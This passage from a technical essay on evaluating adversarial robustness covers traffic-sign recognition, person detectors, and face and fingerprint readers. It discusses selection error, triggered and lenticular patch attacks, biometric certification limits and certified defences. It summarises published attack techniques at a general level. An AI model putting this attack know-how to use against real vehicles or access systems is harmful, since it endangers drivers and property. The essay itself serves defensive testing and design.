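So far we have assumed that the attacker knows the true success rates. An attacker who has only a simulator will choose the condition with the highest simulated rate, and the simulator is likely to overestimate the true rate in that condition. This is called *selection error*.

Write the simulated rate in condition $a$ as $\hat r_a = r_a + e_a$, where $r_a$ is the true rate and $e_a$ is the simulator's error. If $a^*$ is the condition with the highest simulated rate, and the errors average zero in every condition, then

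$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_{a^*}\big] \;\ge\; \max_a r_a \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_{a^*}\big]$$

On average, the simulated success rate of the condition the attacker chooses is at least as high as the best true rate available, and its true rate is at most that high. Suppose there are 20 conditions, whose true rates average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the simulator's errors are independent with the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed, the chosen condition will have a simulated rate of about 0.80 and a true rate of about 0.60, while the best condition will have a true rate of about 0.68. More simulated images wouldn't help, because the simulator would repeat the same errors. The choice can also be much worse than in this example. The overlay simulator ranked first a group of views in which the printed patch almost never worked.

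A defender who uses the same simulator also gets a misleading figure, since 0.80 is higher than anything an attacker could achieve. But subtracting a standard allowance for selection error would be risky, because an attacker can reduce that error with real trials.

The attacker may not need many trials. Suppose the attacker in the two-site example doesn't know whether the sticker works better at site 1 by day or at site 2. With five independent trials of each and a coin toss to settle ties, the attacker would pick the better choice about 86% of the time. With 20 trials of each, that rises to about 99%. Simulation can cut a long list of candidates to a few, which makes this kind of testing practical.

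*DARTS* also designed altered traffic signs and logos, simulated all of them, and printed two of each that had performed well. The traffic signs had an average success rate of 36.65% in simulation, but on the road the two printed signs succeeded in 92.82% of the frames in which the system detected a sign. The logos averaged 65.07% in simulation, while the two printed logos had a success rate of only 52.50% on the road. Selection by simulation appears to have worked very well for the traffic signs and badly for the logos, although the paper suggests that one of the chosen logos had a difficult target label. The table of road results gives the average of two signs for one classifier but only the best sign for another, so the second set of figures looks better partly because of selection.

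In tests of commercial cars by Wang, Xie and colleagues, two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs. Luck is a poor explanation, because if every combination had shared the overall success rate of 6.67%, the chance of even one succeeding in all three runs would have been about 0.9%. Both involved the same car's stop-sign function, against which the researchers tried six designs, so an attacker with access to that car could have found a working design in a handful of runs.

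Three runs still leave some selection error, since three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. The trials also covered few of the conditions that vary by chance. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran them on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm and kept the light within a narrow measured range, so an attacker could only guess whether the results would hold at dusk. Retesting the selected design in the conditions planned for the attack would reduce both problems.

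Selection error therefore protects a defender mainly when the attacker can't rehearse. This is largely true for the vehicle under the drone, and for the door if the reader isn't on sale. Selection error gives a car maker little protection, because an attacker can rent one of its cars and rehearse.

### Attacks built for one condition

Some attacks are designed to be harmless in nearly all conditions. *DARTS* includes signs made by lenticular printing, the technique used for postcards that show a different picture when tilted. A driver and a car's camera view the sign from different heights, so the driver can see one traffic sign while the camera records another.

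In an indoor test, the researchers photographed three such signs from three heights. Each time, the classifier correctly named the sign visible from that position, with full confidence. A tester who labelled each photograph by its appearance would therefore record no errors, however the heights were weighted. The attack succeeds when the driver's view shows a different sign from the camera's, so the tester has to photograph the sign from both positions and compare the results. An average over camera conditions misses this difference because it leaves out the driver's view. Adversarial training doesn't help either, because the camera's image does show the wrong sign.

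Zhu and colleagues designed their patch to work only when the attacker triggers it with the sound-induced blur. In simulation, it succeeded up to 97% of the time with the intended blur and about 1% of the time, on average, with other kinds. Simulated blur from normal driving never triggered it. They chose this design partly because an ordinary patch affects every passing car, so a test vehicle might discover it first.

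If the attacker triggers the patch for only one car in 10,000, and it succeeds against that car 97% of the time, the average success rate over all cars is about 0.01%, which a tester would probably dismiss as noise. Taking more random photographs wouldn't help. The trigger never occurs in ordinary driving, so even a million photographs without a success would be consistent with a patch that works nearly every time the attacker triggers it.

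Varying one condition at a time would miss this attack as well. In tests with a real vehicle, the patch and the blur together hid a stop sign in all 150 frames of the best run, while the blur alone hid it in only 3.3% of frames in its best run. The simulations suggest that the patch alone does almost nothing, so a tester would have to think of combining the two. Any-condition success has the same problem as the average, because the maximum over a family of conditions that omits the trigger will also be close to zero.

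The car in the main road test moved at only 5 km/h, and the sound's maximum feasible range was about six metres. These limits suggest that an attack is less likely, but the low average is still a poor measure of the danger to a car whose owner somebody wants to harm.

### Realistic limits, and limits that fail

A tester's list of what the attacker can choose could grow without end. Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers should base the list on real systems and plausible attackers. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows signs down. An impostor at a guarded door would do better with a disguise that fools both the guard and the camera than with patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

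This is a good argument against spending heavily on a threat just because its any-condition success is 1. A defence can also make a system perform worse when nobody is attacking. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended classifier made more errors than an undefended one on ordinary images but fewer under attack. The defended classifier was the better choice only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. The mixed measure describes what happens when an attacker is present, so the defender still has to weight it by how often attackers will be present.

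But an assumed limit on the attacker can be wrong, as an example in the same paper shows. The best defence then available for a standard set of handwritten digits withstood changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and changed the background pixels freely, which left the digits easy to read but reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. They also drew lines across the image at random angles, and typically needed about six tries to cause an error.

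Random testing might not reveal such a weakness. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) reports that random versions of its image distortions barely affected classifiers, while optimised versions produced confident errors. Light snow with carefully placed flakes harmed classifier performance more than heavy random snow did.

Even Carlini and colleagues, who assume a well-informed attacker, agree that a defender has to assume some limits, because an attacker with none could alter the network itself. The two positions are compatible if the tester states the assumed limits and calculates what would happen if each one failed. In the two-site example, a defender who assumes that the attacker can't choose the time would report 0.60, and add that it rises to 0.90 if the assumption is wrong. For the triggered patch, the equivalent figures are roughly zero and 0.97. That large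 a difference means the defender's safety depends almost entirely on nobody being able to produce the trigger, so protecting the camera from the sound may be a better use of money than photographing the patch from more angles.

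## Setting robustness targets

A tester can report a sticker's success rate in every bin and still leave the defender unsure whether to act, because none of the measures comes with a limit. The limit has to come from the harm that a successful attack would cause. A defender can set one in six steps:

1. State the operating conditions, meaning the distances, angles, light and cameras involved, and what the system does with the camera's output.
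2. Divide the conditions into those the attacker chooses and those left to chance.
3. Set a tolerable rate of harm.
4. Convert it into a limit on the success rate of a single attempt.
5. Sample the conditions at random to find the ordinary success rate, and search for the attacker's best choices. Then measure the success rate at those choices with new attempts.
6. Compare the upper confidence bound with the limit, and report the success rate and number of attempts in every bin.

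### From tolerable harm to a limit per attempt

Suppose a company has an unattended door with a face reader. The attacker chooses the disguise, the pose and the hour, and the reader's response to each try is partly chance. The company expects two serious attacks a year and would tolerate one break-in every 20 years, so each attack may have a 2.5% chance of success. If $H$ is that chance and the attacker gets $N$ independent tries, the limit per try is

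$$p_{\max} = 1 - (1 - H)^{1/N}$$

If the door locks after five tries, the limit is about 0.5% per try. To show with 95% confidence that one kind of disguise stays below that limit, the company would need 592 independent tries without a success.

A road sign can give an attacker far more attempts. If each pass by a car counts as one attempt, rather than each video frame, a sticker that stays up for a day on a road with 1,000 cars a day gets 1,000 attempts. If the car maker tolerates an average of one misread sign per sticker, the limit is 0.1% per pass, and confirming it takes about 3,000 independent passes without a failure. If the sticker stays up for a month, the limit falls to about 0.003%. No road test could confirm that, so the car maker would need other protection, such as checking signs against a map.

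### Repeated attempts, lockouts and second checks

The same formula, turned round, gives the chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

| Success rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 7% | 20% | 30% | 52% | 77% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 40% | 78% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

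A reader that accepts a disguise 7% of the time therefore gives an attacker with ten tries a better than even chance of being accepted at least once. The FIDO Alliance uses this formula to calculate the chance that a stranger's fingerprint matches one of several enrolled fingers.

A lockout limits $N$, and it can matter more than the success rate per attempt. Android's current requirements sort fingerprint and face sensors into three classes, with Class 3 the strongest. A Class 1 sensor may accept up to 30% of fakes, but the phone must require stronger proof, such as a PIN, after three failures. A Class 3 sensor may accept only up to 7%, but the phone may allow 20 failures first. If attempts were independent and both sensors only just met their limits, an attacker would have a 66% chance of fooling the Class 1 sensor before the lockout and a 77% chance of fooling the Class 3 sensor.

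Tries are unlikely to be independent when the attacker keeps presenting the same photograph of the same face. Suppose a face reader always accepts printed photographs of 7% of people and never accepts photographs of anyone else. Ten tries against one person's phone still have only a 7% chance of success. An attacker who tries ten people's phones has a 52% chance of unlocking at least one, because each owner has a separate 7% chance of being vulnerable. The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance. An attacker who tilts the photograph after each failure is searching for a weak angle, so later tries may succeed more often than the first.

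A second camera that must also be fooled would reduce a 7% chance to 0.5% if the two cameras failed independently. If their failures have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance of fooling both is

$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1 - p)$$

which is 3.7% for $\rho = 0.5$ and the full 7% for $\rho = 1$. Two cameras that run the same detector and see the same sticker may well be closer to the second case.

Adding a second sensor makes a system easier to fool if fooling either one is enough. If each of two independent sensors is fooled by 7% of attempts, an attacker who tries each once succeeds 13.5% of the time. Android strongly recommends that phones with several sensors require confirmation from only one, which is convenient but lets the attacker choose the weaker. To limit this, Android requires a lockout on one sensor to also lock any sensor of a lower class, but only recommends locking others of the same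 class.

The arithmetic for a human check is the same as for a second camera. A guard who stops nine impostors in ten reduces a 7% attack success rate to 0.7%, provided the disguises that fool the reader are no better than average at fooling the guard. That assumption fails for a lenticular sign, because the person and the camera see different signs.

### How laboratories test face and fingerprint readers

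Biometric testing is the closest precedent, because laboratories already certify face and fingerprint readers against fakes such as printed photographs and replayed video. ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023) sets out principles for these tests. Fakes made by the same method count as one attack type, even if they copy different people's faces or fingers, and the laboratory calculates a separate acceptance rate for each type.

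ISO compares two invented systems, each facing ten attack types. The first detects every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of every type. ISO considers the first worse for security, since an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. But if the defender can prevent attackers from using that type, the first system is better.

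The usual accuracy figure for a biometric reader is the rate at which it accepts a random stranger. Android Developers Blog (2018) explained that this rate leaves out the active attacker, so it cannot replace a measure of attack success. Android requires a Class 3 sensor to accept fewer than one stranger in 50,000 but allows it to accept up to 7% of fakes, a rate 3,500 times as high.

These are the current limits on accepting fakes:

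| Programme and level | Limit for any one attack type | Limit across attack types |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% | none |
| FIDO, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% | none |
| FIDO, remote face checks | 7% | 4% |
| Android Class 3 | 40% | 7% |
| Android Class 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Android Class 1 | 40% | 30% |

FIDO Alliance applies its main limit to every attack type and requires the laboratory to report the rate for the most successful one, whereas Android applies its strictest limits to groups of types. Besides meeting the overall limit, a Class 3 sensor may accept at most 7% of easily made fakes and 20% of those that are harder to make. If a laboratory tested three easy and three hard types equally often, a sensor could accept 40% of attempts with one hard type and none with the others. Its overall rate would be 6.7%, within the Class 3 limit, but an attacker who knew which type to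 use would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. Android strongly recommends, but does not require, a limit of 7% for each type in Class 3.

FIDO's laboratories test six types of spoof that a layperson could make in a day, such as a photograph on a phone screen, and eight that need up to a week or some skill, such as a paper mask or a video of the person blinking. They must tailor four of the eight to the reader's technology. The test excludes silicone masks and other spoofs that need expert work. For each type, the laboratories make ten attempts for each of 15 people, or 150 in total, and a reader meets the 7% limit if it accepts at most ten of them.

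Ten acceptances in 150 independent attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to 11%, so passing doesn't establish that the rate is below 7%. But a reader with a true rate of 5% for every type would pass all 14 only about 14% of the time, because a chance failure on any one type fails the reader. The FIDO Alliance expects manufacturers to aim well below the limit for this kind of reason. The ten acceptances could also come from one person whose photograph always works or from ten people whose photographs each worked once. The reader passes in both cases, but the risks differ when the attacker can try repeatedly, so a results table should include a rate for each person.

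Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* describes a protocol with two phases, a directed search and a measurement. In the search, the tester moves the fake up, down and sideways in steps of 10 degrees, recording where it unlocks the phone, and also tries different lighting, a smudged lens and a photograph bent at the cheeks. The second phase measures the acceptance rate only at the position that worked most reliably, with at least ten people and ten attempts each. Because these attempts are new, choosing the best position does not bias the measured rate. For a rate near 7%, the minimum of 100 attempts gives a margin of error of about five percentage points if the attempts are independent.

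Even targets with the same percentage can differ in strictness, because they may count tries differently. Android leaves out tries in which the phone couldn't collect enough data to attempt a match, whereas the FIDO Alliance counts them as failed attacks. If 30 of 100 tries produced no usable data and seven unlocked the phone, the rate would be 7% by FIDO's rule and 10% by Android's.

The 7% figure seems to be based on what sensors could already do. When Google introduced it, ID Tech Wire reported that most fingerprint scanners had a rate of about 7%. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* relays criticism that a sensor's rate should be closer to 1% to count as strong. Neither number is based on a tolerable rate of harm. If each attack on the company's door involved five independent tries, a reader that only just met a 7% limit would allow about 0.6 break-ins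 a year, 12 times the tolerable rate.

### What carries over to road signs and patches

A car maker could use much of the same method by grouping stickers by how the attacker makes them, measuring a success rate for each type and applying the limit to the type with the highest rate. The FIDO Alliance treats each make and model of printer as a separate type, which would suit patches because printing changes them so much. Laboratories also check that each fake can fool a biometric reader without spoof detection. The equivalent for a patch is to show that the print works on an undefended detector, because a bad print would make any defence look good.

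FIDO's testers must also use the same threshold to measure both how often a biometric reader accepts fakes and how often it rejects the right person. Tests of patch defences need the same rule, because a defence that blanks out anything suspicious may stop every patch but also remove pedestrians from the image.

The numerical limits for face unlock on phones do not transfer to road-sign recognition. A phone can ask for a PIN when it can't confirm a face, but a car that can't confirm a stop sign must still either brake or keep going. An attacker needs access to a particular phone and gets a limited number of tries, while a sticker on a sign is exposed to every passing car. Android's testers place the fake face 20 to 80 centimetres from the phone, so a grid of angles covers most of the relevant conditions. A road test must also include long distances, weather and speed. Finally, a single success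 unlocks a phone, whereas hiding a sign usually takes many successes in a row.

The attack types also differ, because Android's protocol mainly covers copies of the user's face and leaves out patterns designed to fool the matcher, such as adversarial patches. It states that such patterns might work in future. An attacker can compute a new patch for each defence. ISO warns that error rates for one set of fakes may not apply to another, and that even for fingerprints it is easy to define tens of thousands of types of fake. A fixed catalogue of patches can therefore only be a minimum test, and the tester has to add attacks optimised against the system in use.

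### The 2025 comparison of patch defences

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences, mostly on the task of detecting people who carry a patch meant to hide them. Most of the defences look for the patch and remove it before the detector runs. The score is average precision (AP) for people, so higher is better for the defender. These are results on digital images, over many attacks and 11 detectors:

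| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% |

Without a defence, the mean was 30.7%. The top three defences are within 0.6 points of each other on the mean but 15 points apart on the minimum, which is the score under the worst attack, so the minimum is much more useful for choosing between them. The choice also depends on the detector. With CenterNet, NutNet's minimum was 62.7% and PAD's was 41.0%, but with RetinaNet, PAD was ahead by 79.4% to 71.2%. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

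For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 types of patch and took 540 frames with a phone, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, five levels of light and angles from −90° to 90°. The attacks weakened as distance increased, and AP rose from 60% to 85%. Brighter light weakened the attacks and improved the defences' results. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30° of straight ahead, where AP was 30–50% lower than at other angles.

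A single average would hide that weakness. Suppose a defence scores 40% within 30 degrees of straight ahead and 80% elsewhere. The frontal range is a third of the 180 degrees tested, so an equally weighted average over all angles is about 67%. If nine-tenths of a camera's views are frontal, the average falls to 44%, and an attacker who can face the camera can reduce the score to 40%. Averaging AP over bins is only approximate, because AP isn't a simple success rate. The weak angles are also the ones at which a camera would normally see somebody walking towards it.

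The improvement at steep angles, at long distances and in bright light may come from the patch failing by itself, as flat patches tend to when seen from the side, rather than from the defences working better. Telling these explanations apart requires the undefended detector's score in the same bin. The bins are also small, because five light levels and three distances make 15 combinations, and 540 frames allow only 18 per patch in each combination before they are divided by angle.

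Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences which do well on digital images generally also do well in print, but PAD was an exception. Many other defences overtook it in the physical test because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

They also tested attacks designed with full knowledge of each defence. Some defences, such as SAC, were easy to bypass, while PAD held up well. They attribute this to PAD's large, complex model, which makes it hard for the attacker to optimise a patch. This is limited reassurance, because a better search method might still succeed.

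New attack types caused problems even without such knowledge. The original NAPGuard scored between 69% and 84% against five kinds of patch, but only 50% and 52% against two others. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on a larger collection that excluded those two, it scored about 85% or more on the five and 71% and 73% on the two. The larger collection helped, but scores were still lower on the patch types left out of training. A defender should therefore keep some attack types out of training and apply the limit to those as well.

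### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given picture, no patch up to a stated size can change the system's correct answer, whatever the patch's pattern or position. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures for which the proof succeeds. *Clean accuracy* is the share that the system gets right with no patch. Certified accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because one possible patch reproduces the pixels it covers and leaves the picture unchanged.

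Many of these defences work by masking parts of the image. If a mask covers the whole patch, the patch can't affect the network's output for that masked image. The defence runs the network with enough different masks that, wherever an allowed patch is placed, at least one covers it. It then combines the outputs so that the patch can't override the results from images where it is fully covered. For a detector, the proof also requires that enough of the object remains visible in those images.

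Zheng and colleagues included two certified defences for detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Under an existing attack called T-SEA, these were the AP scores with a detector called YOLOv3:

| Defence | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.5% | 68.3% | not reported |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.2% | 68.9% | not reported |
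| NutNet (no guarantee) | 87.4% | 84.0% | 82.1% |

NutNet looks much better, but its score measures performance against only one attack, T-SEA, and a patch designed to defeat NutNet might do far more damage. The scores for the certified defences also measure performance against T-SEA, not certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is guaranteed against every allowed patch, so it can only be the same or lower. A fair comparison would set ObjectSeeker's certified accuracy beside NutNet's score under the strongest adaptive attack anyone can find.

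The guarantee holds only under its assumptions. ObjectSeeker needs limits on the number and size of the patches, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of patches. Both defences address patches that hide objects, so their proofs don't cover patches that create false ones. A proof about patches also doesn't cover blur across the whole picture, a pattern that covers all of a person's clothes, or a sign that the detector would miss at dusk even without a patch.

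A robustness certificate covers only patches up to a certain share of the picture, but a printed patch has a fixed physical size and fills more of the picture as the car approaches. A patch that fills 2% of the picture at 20 metres fills about 8% at 10 metres, so a certificate for patches of up to 2% would not cover it once the car was closer than 20 metres. A defender therefore has to convert the size limit into a minimum distance and check that the car can recognise the sign before it gets that close.

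Certification covers the worst case over patterns and positions, but certified accuracy is still an average over pictures. If it is 60%, the other 40% of pictures have no guarantee, and an attacker who can choose the scene will look for one that resembles them. The defender should therefore report certified accuracy by bin too.

### Choosing between a worst-case target and a tolerance

If a system meets a worst-case target, an attacker gains nothing by choosing among the stated conditions. But sampling can never confirm that a system meets such a target, and meeting it may require sacrificing accuracy when nobody is attacking. Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events. They also show that on some problems it can need arbitrarily many training examples, while a classifier allowed a small share of failures needs no more than ordinary training does.

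A tolerance can be achievable and testable, as the biometric limits show, but an attacker may exploit the failures it allows. For example, Android's overall limit of 7% still allows one type of attack to succeed 40% of the time.

The mixed measure is the better target for most defenders. It takes the worst case over the attacker's choices and allows some failures from conditions left to chance. FIDO's limit for each attack type already has this form. The measure depends on listing the attacker's choices correctly, so the defender should also test conditions just outside the list and report how much the result changes.

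If the system can't meet the limit, the defender can change something other than the model. The company with the door needs to keep an attack's chance of success to 2.5% or less, and its reader accepts the best disguise on 7% of tries. Suppose the company posts a guard who independently stops nine impostors in ten, and it also cuts the number of tries per attack from five to three. The chance of success falls from 30% to about 2.1%, which meets the target. If the disguises that fool the reader also tend to fool the guard, the chance could be as high as 20%, so the company should test the two together.
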